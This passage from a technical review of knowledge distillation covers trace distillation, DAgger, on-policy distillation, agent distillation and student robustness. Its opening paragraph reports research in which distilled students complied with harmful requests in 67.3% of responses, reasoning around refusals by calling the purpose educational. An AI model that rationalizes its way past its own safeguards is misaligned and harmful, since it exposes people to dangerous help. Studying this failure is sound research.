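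The same training on mathematics traces made Ren and colleagues' models comply with harmful requests much more often. The traces contain no such requests, so the loss gives the student no guidance on how to respond to them. In 67.3% of responses, the student reasoned its way to complying, for example by concluding that the purpose was educational. The rate was 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the traces, and 6.3% before either kind of training. The researchers suspect that the student had learned to look for a way around obstacles, and treated its own tendency to refuse as one.

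### Matching the data

Ren and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same questions for the same number of updates, and fine-tuning on traces did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that fine-tuning is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and reinforcement learning is sensitive to the reward setup.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the amount of data instead. In reinforcement learning, the model makes eight attempts at every question, whereas fine-tuning data often contain one trace per question. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Students that learned from one correct trace per question did worse. With 39,000 correct traces, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, they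 nearly matched it. Adding 98,000 traces with wrong answers closed the remaining gap, perhaps because many of those traces contain correct steps.

Traces from a version of the student's base model trained with reinforcement learning transferred better than traces from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The best large data set took 90% of its traces from the reinforcement-learned model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and the student trained on it did better than the reinforcement-learned model. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a teacher should fit its student. The student still relied on the exploration already done during reinforcement learning.

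Formatting may also affect these averages. The student trained on one Qwen3-14B trace per question scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, and the untrained model scored 9.2%. Guessing would score about 10%, since the test has up to ten options per question.

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to the wider range of solution methods it contains. They had a language model label the methods in the traces and found 138, most of them rare. Larger data sets included more of the rare methods, and students trained on them used those methods more often, and successfully, on tests outside mathematics. This added variety is the closest parallel to the robot arm's extra starting poses. The evidence is correlational because the researchers did not remove the rare methods from a large data set to see whether transfer suffered.

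### What reinforcement learning may add

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest why the two methods might still differ. A trace combines operations, such as substituting one expression into another, with decisions about which earlier result to use next. If the training data show one standard solution per problem, the same operations always occur together, and a student can reproduce the sequence without learning that its parts can be separated. Reinforcement learning makes the model try variations and rewards the ones that work.

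Filtering traces for correct answers also favours steps that tend to lead to success, but trace distillation does this only once, on the teacher's attempts. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection, each time on attempts by the improved model. Neither method favours a step that never appears in any attempt.

Kong and colleagues tested the idea on chains of text operations. Reinforcement learning on whole chains taught a model the single operations about as well as direct practice did, and let it solve new combinations of them. When they left an operation out of this training, practising it in isolation did not make up for the omission, but practising chains that contained it did. The best results came from fine-tuning that covered every operation, followed by reinforcement learning on new combinations.

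The wider dispute is still open. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better in models that process images and text, and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), some methods seemed to beat fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning only because of software bugs, and did worse than that sequence once researchers fixed the bugs. The evidence no longer supports the claim that fine-tuned students always memorize. Students do transfer badly when they learn from answers without reasoning, one fixed prompt or too little training, but capable students trained on varied, correct traces can transfer about as well as reinforcement-learned models, at least in reasoning.

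### Following the teacher or falling back on old habits

Test scores don't show whether a student in a new situation is still acting like its teacher or has returned to the habits it had before distillation. A game student that started from random weights has no such habits. For language models, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) traces individual sentences to their likely source.

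They had distilled models answer questions from AIME 2024 and a graduate-level science test. They then fed each response back into the distilled model, its teacher and the original student, and recorded how probable each model found every sentence given the text before it. A sentence's probability was the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, which keeps long sentences from looking improbable merely because they are long. The classification works as follows:

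- Shared: all three models give the sentence about the same probability.
- Teacher: the teacher gives it a clearly higher probability than the original student does.
- Student: the original student gives it a clearly higher probability than the teacher does.
- Boosted: teacher and original student roughly agree, but the distilled model's probability is different, and usually higher.

If the probabilities are 0.50 for the teacher, 0.20 for the original student and 0.60 for the distilled model, the sentence counts as a teacher sentence. If they are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.80, it counts as boosted.

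The study covered R1's 7-billion-parameter student, a later 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student, and a model trained on the 800 examples of LIMO's second version. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% on average, so the distilled models did not simply revert. Teacher sentences were more common in correct responses, and most common near the start of a response, where the model analyses the question and plans. In the two DeepSeek students, boosted sentences were more common in incorrect responses, which suggests that distillation can also strengthen habits that don't help.

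Liu and colleagues used this to choose training data. For each question, they picked the trace with the most teacher sentences. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 56.2% with random choice to 58.7%. Choosing the longest trace gave 57.9%, so length accounts for much of the gain.

The method is biased towards the teacher, because each sentence follows text that the distilled model has already written in the teacher's style, and the teacher assigns a higher probability to further sentences in that style. The test questions were new, but their subjects were not far from the training data, which for R1's student was mostly mathematics and code. The study therefore shows that students keep following their teachers on new problems of a familiar kind. It does not show what they do with requests that resemble nothing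 in the traces.

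## Single answers and interaction with an environment

A student trained on its teacher's trajectories learns what to do in the situations the teacher reached. Once the student acts by itself, its own actions affect what it sees next, and a mistake such as missing a ball can lead to situations that appear nowhere in the recordings. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift. It can also occur in language models, because a long answer is a sequence of decisions, even though a slip in a proof changes nothing outside the text. Some students of game-playing agents have nevertheless done well on recordings alone.

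### How small errors add up

The standard argument appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose that in the situations the teacher visits, the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability e. In the worst case, the first departure puts the student on unfamiliar ground for good, and it pays the full cost at every remaining step. A departure at step 1 then costs up to T, one at step 2 up to T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most

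e · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = e · T(T + 1)/2,

which is on the order of eT².

Now suppose the student's error rate is e in the situations that its own actions lead to. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Each of the T steps adds at most e · u, so the extra loss is at most ueT. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T, but u can be as large as T when mistakes are irreversible, and the advantage disappears.

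With e = 0.001 and T = 100, eT² is 10 and eT is 0.1, before multiplying each by a constant. A simple case comes close to the larger figure. Suppose a student copies a bit along a chain of 100 positions, reading its own last output each time, and flips the bit by mistake once in a thousand copies. After one flip, every later bit is wrong until a second flip undoes the first. The student gets 4.7 bits wrong on average, but would get 0.1 wrong if it always read the correct previous bit. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen with the same formula.

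### Why long answers survive

For a 10,000-token answer with the same error rate, the chance of never departing from the teacher is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. If every departure ruined the answer, about one answer in 20,000 would be correct. R1's students learned from fixed traces that averaged more than 5,000 tokens, yet the 32-billion-parameter student solved most of the AIME 2024 problems. The bound is correct, but it describes a worst case that text rarely resembles. For the 10,000-token answer, eT² is 100,000, ten times the highest cost possible over 10,000 steps, so the bound doesn't exclude any outcome.

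Many of the student's departures from the teacher are harmless. A proof can continue with "so" or "hence", and a teacher that samples its tokens would also vary between attempts. Other departures are mistakes, but the student can correct them. If it makes ten mistakes in 10,000 tokens and needs 50 tokens to notice and fix each one, the corrections take up 5% of the answer. The question also stays unchanged in the context, so the student can always start again, whereas an Atari agent can't undo the loss of a life.

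All this depends on the student detecting its own mistakes. Repetition caused most of the wrong answers in one small student trained on long DeepSeek traces, and the student may have failed to detect that it was repeating itself. A good teacher's traces seldom contain loops, so they provide few examples of how to get out of one.

### When recordings are enough

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how much reward a student loses after training on n recorded trajectories with the loss −log π, which is also the loss in trace distillation. They first assumed a teacher that always takes the same action in the same situation, and a student network that can represent the teacher's policy exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student's lost reward is then at most

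8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

R is the largest total reward a trajectory can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the student could learn. The length T does not appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to length, not to its square. If a grader gives the whole answer a 0 or a 1, then R = 1 and the loss does not depend on length.

The proof works with whole trajectories. Let ρ be the probability that the student departs from the teacher at least once in a trajectory. The lost reward is at most R · ρ. Both models see the same situations up to the first departure, so ρ is the same whichever one chooses the actions, and errors measured on the teacher's trajectories do not grow on the student's. Minimizing −log π over all the steps of a trajectory fits the probability of the whole trajectory, and ρ then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This requires the student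 to use the same weights at every step, as game networks and language models do, because with separate weights for each step, log|Π| would grow with T.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, using teachers trained by reinforcement learning. When they lengthened the episodes and rescaled the reward to match, the student's shortfall stayed the same on the robot and shrank slightly on BeamRider. Simplified experiments with text generation gave a similar but less clear result.

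R1's students don't meet the theorem's conditions. They learn from randomly sampled traces, and when the teacher's outputs are random, the lost reward generally shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. A 1.5-billion-parameter student presumably can't represent the policy of a 671-billion-parameter teacher either. The same paper proves that letting the student act during training brings no general improvement when the student can represent the teacher and shares weights across steps. Where practitioners do see a benefit, one likely reason is that the student is too weak to copy its teacher exactly.

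### Interaction is not the dividing line

The student of Rusu and colleagues never played during training, yet in several games it matched or beat its teacher. The recordings it learned from were unusually well suited to this because they included many small mistakes and showed how the teacher recovered from them. The teacher made a deliberate random move about 45 times a minute, and the buffer stored what the teacher preferred to do next. A single late move also rarely decides an Atari game, so u is small most of the time.

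Covariate shift can also arise without an external environment. Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, with its guess for the previous letter as an extra input. Its guesses became part of its later input, much as a language model's own tokens become part of its context. A version that ignored the previous letter identified 82% of characters. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and training with the program's own guesses raised it to 85.5%. More than half of the total gain therefore came from including the program's own errors in the training data.

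The important factors in both settings are how much later situations depend on earlier actions, whether a mistake can be undone, and whether the training data include examples of undoing it.

### Backtracking in the traces

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) proved how much the last of these can matter. They model reasoning as a search through a graph. A path leads from the starting point to a fork with W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch has K consecutive stages, and each stage has L parallel edges between the same two points. The model chooses its next edge based only on its current edge and direction of travel. Before fine-tuning, it chooses at random among the available edges.

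Fine-tuning on shortest paths to the target teaches the model to keep moving forward. These paths contain no dead ends, so the model still retreats at random. With L = 5 edges per stage, five of the six exits at the near end of each stage lead forward again, and a model that takes one of them returns to the dead end. To leave a wrong branch, it has to get past all K stages without this happening, so the expected search time across W branches is on the order of W · Lᴷ steps. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for length, teaches the model to keep retreating until it reaches the fork, which reduces the search to the order of W · K steps. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 stages and 5 edges, the model trained with reinforcement learning needed about 900 steps, while the Lᴷ factor in the fine-tuned model's search time is 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion.

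Fine-tuning a fresh model on traces from the model trained with reinforcement learning also reduces the search time to the order of W · K. These traces include wrong branches and the steps back out of them, so the fresh model can learn to backtrack by ordinary imitation. The exponential gap therefore arises because the data lacks backtracking, not because fine-tuning can't teach it. DeepSeek gave much the same reason for training small models on R1's traces instead of human-written solutions.

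A real language model is less limited than the one in the theorem because it can read what it has already tried. Wei and Kim show that blocking edges the search has already used cuts the time after shortest-path training to the order of W · K · L. With five edges per stage, that leaves a factor of about five instead of billions.

### DAgger, step by step

A teacher's traces contain the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker student will make others. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects training data from those as well. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

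1. The teacher performs the task, and the student trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The student performs the task. In early rounds, the teacher may take some of the actions to keep the student from getting hopelessly lost.
3. For every situation that came up, the teacher states what it would have done.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the student trains again on the whole collection.
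5. After the last round, the developer keeps the version that did best on a validation test.

The number of rounds has to grow roughly with T. The best version then has an extra cost of about ueT plus a constant, where e is the lowest error rate a single policy could reach on all the collected data. If no available policy imitates the teacher well in those situations, e is large and the guarantee is weak.

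In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the student steered from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce its falls from the track, because the laps were all alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., a student trained only on an expert planner's play often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings did not show what to do right in front of one. With DAgger, the student reached such positions itself and learned what the planner would do there.

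It is tedious for a human driver to give the right steering angle for thousands of unusual positions. A trained network can evaluate any situation with little computation, so the method suits distillation better than learning from human demonstrations, where it was first tried.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

Thinking Machines Lab cites DAgger as an inspiration for its version of on-policy distillation. The loss is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over situations s that the student reaches:

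KL(π‖q) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ log π(a | s) − log q(a | s) ].

The student draws its tokens from π, so the bracket for the token it actually wrote is an unbiased estimate of the sum. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The student writes answers to a set of prompts, and the program stores the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher reads each answer in a single pass and computes the probability it would have given each token. It writes nothing itself.
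3. Each token receives the score log q − log π.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the token's score is log 0.1 = −2.3. If the student gives it 20% and the teacher 60%, the score is log 3 = +1.1. An ordinary reinforcement learner would get one score for the whole answer.

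In one example, a small student model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalized the phrases that began this wrong line of thought. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it.

On-policy distillation raised the lab's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter student from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would have taken nine times as much compute if the teacher's answers already existed, and about thirty times as much if someone had to generate them. The lab extrapolated the fine-tuning curve to make this comparison, but the Qwen team's measurements also favour on-policy distillation.

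| Qwen team's results | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The GPU hours leave out what it cost to train the teacher.

DAgger trains the student on the teacher's action, while this method only scores actions the student has tried. As Song and Zheng explain, a negative score on one token doesn't indicate which token should replace it. The method does little to directly raise the probability of a token that the teacher prefers but the student almost never writes. This is one reason developers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers first.

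Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that a small reverse-KL step can lower the student's reward even when the teacher is clearly better. The example below illustrates their argument with three possible answers and a small idealized step that multiplies each answer's probability by (q/π)^0.1, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

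| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 60% | 14.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 48.2% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 39% | 37.3% |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.605 | 0.386 |

The teacher almost never gives the mediocre answer, so the step takes probability away from it, and more of that probability goes to the bad answer than to the excellent one. A student that reached the teacher's probabilities would end up with a higher reward, but one that can't match them might not. With the forward loss, −Σ q log π, the corresponding small step changes the reward by the step size times the teacher's average reward minus the student's, so the reward rises whenever the teacher's average is higher.

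Agrawal and colleagues also object to scoring each token on its own, because an early choice may look fine but lead to a poor result later. They construct a two-step task in which token-by-token scoring settles at a reward of 1/3, while counting later consequences gives 2/5. Thinking Machines Lab found no practical benefit from counting later tokens, so it is unclear how often the difference matters in ordinary training.

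### Where the teacher's signal fades

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher can evaluate text it would not have written, which becomes harder as the student's text gets longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues collected answers of more than 16,000 tokens from R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student, cut them off at various points, and had the teacher, JustRL-1.5B, continue them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it continued from 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points higher when it continued from 16,000.

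In answers that long, the student has often already gone wrong, so the figures may exaggerate the decline for ordinary answers. Still, they suggest that the condition behind DAgger's guarantee can fail in text. If even the teacher can't correct an answer after 16,000 tokens, the early mistake that spoiled it took away nearly all the reward, so u is not small.

Training runs showed the same problem. Li, Zuo and colleagues tested six limits on the length of the student's answers, training for 200 steps with each. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. Very short answers gave the student too little to learn from. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run, and the overlap between the student's and teacher's likely tokens suddenly fell. With the longest limit, the student's uncertainty rose first at the end of its answers and then spread towards the beginning.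 The teacher's uncertainty changed similarly, which is consistent with unfamiliar text making the teacher's scores noisy and the noise then destabilizing the student.

Larger models may do better, but the result conflicts with the simplest reading of the eT² argument, under which the student's own trajectories should help most on long tasks.

### Agents that use tools

When a language model uses tools, its situation includes the tools' outputs as well as the text so far. If it deletes the wrong file, correcting its reasoning afterward doesn't restore the file. Distilling such agents is therefore closer to the Atari setting, though how close depends on the tools.

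Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, used tools that mostly just return information. Their teacher, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered questions in rounds of thought, action and observation. An action was a short program that could calculate or search Wikipedia, and the observation was its output. They gave the teacher 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems, dropped the failed attempts, and fine-tuned small students on the rest. The loss was

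−Σₜ log π(thoughtₜ, actionₜ | question, earlier rounds).

It left out the observations because the environment supplies them and the student does not need to predict them. The table gives average accuracy over four factual and four mathematical tests.

| Student's parameters | Reasoning traces only | Reasoning traces plus retrieved text | Agent trajectories | Agent trajectories with two additions |
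|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.6% | 15.9% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.2% | 24.6% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| 3 billion | 27.7% | 28.5% | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| 7 billion | 33.5% | 32.1% | 39.9% | 42.6% |

The students gained most where a small model lacks facts or miscalculates. On MATH-500, however, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 62.2%, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on plain reasoning, probably because Qwen models have already been trained extensively to solve such problems in prose.

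The first addition starts each of the teacher's trajectories with the opening step of an ordinary worked solution. The second has the student propose eight actions at every step, run them, discard those that crash, and pick one with the most common output. This works because running a calculation eight times does no harm, but it wouldn't suit an action like sending an email, since the student would have to send all eight to compare them. The agents also took at most five steps, so errors had little chance to compound.

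Repairing software takes many turns. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), students with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to fix reported bugs by searching, editing and testing real code. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and the training set had 2,338 tasks. At each turn, the teacher acted with probability β, and otherwise the student did. In both cases, the teacher recorded the action it would take, and the student trained on that action. β fell towards zero during training, so the student gradually took control. A second variant let the student act for the first part of each task and had the teacher finish it.

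The test was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, of which 466 ran in the researchers' setup.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (293 tasks) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on successful teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
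| Teacher and student alternate at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger did best at both model sizes, beating on-policy distillation by 18 tasks with the smaller model and 17 with the larger, though either gap alone could be chance. The more striking result is that plain imitation, meaning fine-tuning on the teacher's trajectories, produced about 70% of DAgger's total gain, even though early mistakes in this interactive task can ruin everything that follows. Covariate shift lowered these students' scores by only a few points.

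Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured the shift by having the 4-billion-parameter student attempt 100 tasks and computing its reverse KL divergence from the teacher in the situations it reached. With fine-tuning on teacher trajectories, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. The student was moving away from the teacher in the situations it reached itself, even as it kept learning from the teacher's trajectories. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

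On-policy distillation had a different weakness. Early in training, the student soon gets stuck on long tasks, so the teacher keeps scoring situations where success is unlikely. With DAgger, the teacher takes some of the turns, which keeps early attempts productive. After about 3,000 training samples, the on-policy student solved 13 of 100 test tasks and the DAgger student solved 20. DAgger also needs only the teacher's written actions, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

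### Copying agents that hide their reasoning

Many commercial models show their actions but hide their reasoning. A developer distilling such an agent has roughly what Rusu and colleagues had, a record of situations and moves. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses the recorded actions as hints during training instead of as text to imitate.

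They collected successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model whose reasoning they could withhold or reveal. For each training task they turned the shortest successful run into a hint, which was either the full list of tool calls, the names of the tools alone, or a summary in the student's own words. A single network then played both roles. As teacher it saw the hint, and as student it did not. Training maximized

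α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_student.

J_teacher is the reward of the hinted attempts minus β · KL(teacher‖student), so the teacher's score drops when it makes moves that the student would be very unlikely to make without the hint. J_student trains the student without the hint on the same attempts, weighted by their reward, with a similar penalty. The researchers also tried an on-policy version, in which the unhinted student makes its own attempts and is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty for diverging from the hinted teacher.

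The results are for Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks. In TravelPlanner, an agent plans trips under constraints, and in the retail part of τ-Bench, it handles customer requests.

| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuning on actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 23.5% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and actions, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
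| Hints, on-policy version | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| Hints, both roles trained (α = 0.5) | 41.1% | 30.6% |

A student trained with hints but without DeepSeek's reasoning did at least as well as one trained to imitate that reasoning. The margin on τ-Bench is within the spread between runs, and the TravelPlanner result for α = 0.5 varied by about seven points. The other hinted settings scored 40.7% and 44.1% on TravelPlanner, which makes the advantage there more convincing. The student had to generate its own reasoning for why the recorded actions made sense, and the reward indicated when it had succeeded. Imitating the recorded actions alone requires no such reasoning and provides no reward. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters seemed to need more help, since it did best on search tasks outside its training after learning from the full reasoning.

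Hints can harm a student that relies on long written reasoning. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), on-policy distillation from a teacher that could see privileged information, such as the solution, lowered the mathematics scores of five reasoning models by up to 17% of their original value. The loss grew with the amount of information that only the teacher could see. Ordinary on-policy distillation, without this information, improved such models. The privileged teacher penalized tokens with which the student began to reconsider a step, and the trained models checked their work and backtracked less often. A teacher that already has the solution rarely needs to backtrack, so its probabilities discourage the backtracking that the student needs to solve the problem without the solution.

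## Whether the student is more robust than its teacher

A student that copies a game-playing agent is sometimes more robust than the agent. It may score higher than its teacher on new levels, or keep choosing the same move when noise appears on the screen. Weltevrede and colleagues' bound partly explains this by the variety of the training data. Two other groups looked for the cause in how the teacher had learned, and their explanations can be checked against how developers train language models.

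### Copying a policy into a fresh network

Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that reinforcement learning does lasting damage to a network. Early in training, an agent sees only situations near the start of a game and gets poor estimates of how good its moves are. As it learns, it sees more of the game and its estimates improve, so the network has to move past what it learned from the early data.

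The researchers first tested the idea on image classification, where they could control how the training data changed. They trained a network for 2,500 passes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. During the first 1,000 passes, they either supplied only part of the data and gradually added the rest, or gave wrong labels and gradually corrected them. The remaining 1,500 passes used the full, correct data. At the end, the network's accuracy on the training images was almost normal, but its accuracy on new images was still clearly lower than normal.

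A fresh network trained on the damaged network's labels reached normal accuracy on new images. The damaged network still labelled its training images about as well as a healthy one, so the student was in effect starting again with good data. The result shows that the fault was in the damaged network's weights, not in its labels for those images.

A game agent can't start again from scratch, because a beginner never reaches the later situations it needs to learn from. Igl and colleagues addressed this problem with a distillation method called Iterated Relearning (ITER). An agent learns by reinforcement for a while, and then a fresh network learns to match its action probabilities and value estimates. This student replaces the agent and continues learning, and the cycle can repeat many times.

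ITER raised agents' average score on new levels in tests on six games from Procgen, a benchmark of sixteen games with program-generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game. On Climber, ITER raised the score on new levels but not on the training levels, as one would expect if relearning mainly improved generalization. On BigFish, it raised both scores. In a separate task where the agent crosses a chain of rooms, ITER helped most on the layouts with the most rooms, which agents probably learn to solve last.

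ITER is not a pure test of distillation, however. The student's loss also included reinforcement-learning terms, and performance fell when the researchers removed them.

### Noisy screens and ten training levels

In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) distilled each agent only once, after it had finished training. On four Atari games, they compared a DQN with two fresh students, one that copied its Q-values and one that copied its chosen actions. They then added random noise to the screens, or blended two screens into one, and checked whether each network still chose the same action.

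Both students were steadier than the teacher under random noise. The one that copied actions was the steadiest, and it matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games. Its loss included a bonus for spreading probability over several actions, which may have contributed to its steadiness. Random noise is a mild test, since an adversary would look for the change that does the most harm.

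The Procgen teachers learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, on only ten levels per game. Fresh students learned to match the teachers' action probabilities on those levels. On new levels, the students did significantly better than their teachers in BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber. The paper lists no such gain for the benchmark's other games, which include Heist, Maze and Miner.

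Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), gives a more cautious account. Distillation slightly narrowed the gap between scores on training levels and new levels in most games, but not in Maze. Where the teacher's gap was moderate, the student scored about the same as the teacher on new levels, or slightly higher in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Jumper and StarPilot. In two games where the teacher had almost no gap, the student improved on both training and new levels. Results were mixed in games with a large gap, where a student that generalizes better would be most useful.

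### Why learning values encourages memorization

Lyle and colleagues trace the problem to temporal-difference learning, the method by which DQNs learn their Q-values. After each move, the network adjusts its estimate for the situation it was in towards

reward + γ · (its estimate for the next situation).

The target contains one of the network's own estimates, so it changes as the network learns. Early in training those estimates carry little information, and the target is mostly the immediate reward. Rewards change abruptly, since the frame in which the ball hits a brick earns points and the frames just before and after it earn none. The true value of a situation usually changes much less between frames, because neighbouring frames lead to nearly the same future.

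The mathematics is simplest for a table that stores one value per situation. Split the table's error into patterns, each with a number λ such that the pattern's average value in the next situation is λ times its value in the current one. A pattern with λ = 1 is the same everywhere, and one with λ = −1 changes sign at every step. Under temporal-difference learning, the error in each pattern shrinks over training time t in proportion to

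exp[−t · (1 − γλ)].

With γ = 0.99, the constant pattern shrinks at a rate of 0.01 and the alternating one at 1.99, about 200 times as fast. If the table learned directly from the true values, every pattern would shrink at a rate of 1. Temporal-difference learning therefore fits the jagged parts of the value function first and its broad shape last.

If similar-looking screens have very different target values, a neural network has to learn to tell them apart. Lyle and colleagues argue that it learns to treat each situation separately and keeps doing so after the targets become smoother. To measure this, they trained a network on one situation at a time and recorded how its predictions for others changed. In Atari games with frequent rewards, training a DQN on one situation came to affect its other predictions less than it would in a network with random weights, so the DQN behaved more like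 a lookup table. This did not happen when there was no reward to fit. In Procgen agents with separate policy and value networks, the value network behaved more like a lookup table than the policy network did early in training.

A fresh student avoids this history because its targets come from the finished teacher, stay fixed, and contain the broad shape of the value function from the first update. If it copies only the action probabilities, it doesn't have to fit values. This matters for PPO agents because their policy usually shares a network with the value estimates and can learn unhelpful patterns from them.

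The evidence linking table-like learning to poor scores on new levels is weaker. Lyle points out in the thesis that the measurements cover only situations from the training levels, and a new level may look quite different. Temporal-difference learning is also not the only possible cause. Igl and colleagues' image classifiers showed lasting damage without it, so changing targets or data may be enough.

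### What could remain in language models

DeepSeek scored R1's attempts against their group's average, so training didn't require a learned value function to estimate future reward. The temporal-difference explanation therefore doesn't apply to teachers trained this way, but it could apply to language models trained with PPO, which normally learns a value function alongside the policy.

Language-model teachers also start from pretrained weights, so they have learned to represent text before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a game agent has to learn visual features while its training targets are least accurate. Another of Igl and colleagues' image experiments suggests that this difference matters. They trained networks first on altered data and then on correct data. The networks generalized well when the first phase had taught them almost nothing useful, and worse when it had taught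 them useful but inferior features, which they seem to have reused. Pretraining also teaches useful features, but there is little reason to think they are inferior, because it draws on far broader data than reinforcement learning on mathematics.

The students also start from pretrained weights, and Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiment showed how much a student can retain from them. Distillation can't remove weaknesses that came from the student's own pretraining.

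The changing data is the part of the explanation that could still apply. During reinforcement learning, a language model trains on its own attempts, which change as it improves. A student that learns from a fixed set of the finished teacher's answers doesn't train on changing data, whichever pretrained model it starts from. If the changes do lasting damage to the teacher, the student could avoid that damage.

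One could test whether the student is more robust than its teacher by distilling a model trained with reinforcement learning back into its own base model. Teacher and student would then have the same size, design and pretraining, and only the teacher would have gone through reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab has already trained students this way, as have Li, Zuo and colleagues, but both groups' headline results are scores on ordinary mathematics tests, which don't measure robustness.

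Hou and colleagues' best student comes closer to being more robust than its teacher. It beat the teacher, which was trained with reinforcement learning, on tests outside mathematics. But a tenth of the student's training traces came from another model, and that variety may explain the gain.

A pretrained student can also forget, as Qwen3-32B did when trained on its own responses, so it could lose robustness in one area while gaining it in another. A useful experiment would match the teacher's and student's performance on ordinary problems, then compare them on altered problems and unrelated tasks.

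### Distillation and what researchers add to it

In some reports of robust students, the robustness comes more from additional training objectives than from distillation. *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Ong and colleagues, 2020) introduced A2PD, a form of policy distillation designed to withstand tiny changes that an attacker makes to the screen to mislead the network. One part of its loss raises the probability of the teacher's action and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other actions. The other part makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

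The reasoning is easiest to follow through the gap between the probability of the teacher's action and that of its closest rival. Suppose there are six actions and the student gives the teacher's choice 60%. If one rival has 30%, the gap is 30 points. If the other five share the remaining 40% equally, each has 8% and the gap is 52 points. For a small change δ to the screen,

gap after the change ≈ gap before + δ · (slope of the gap).

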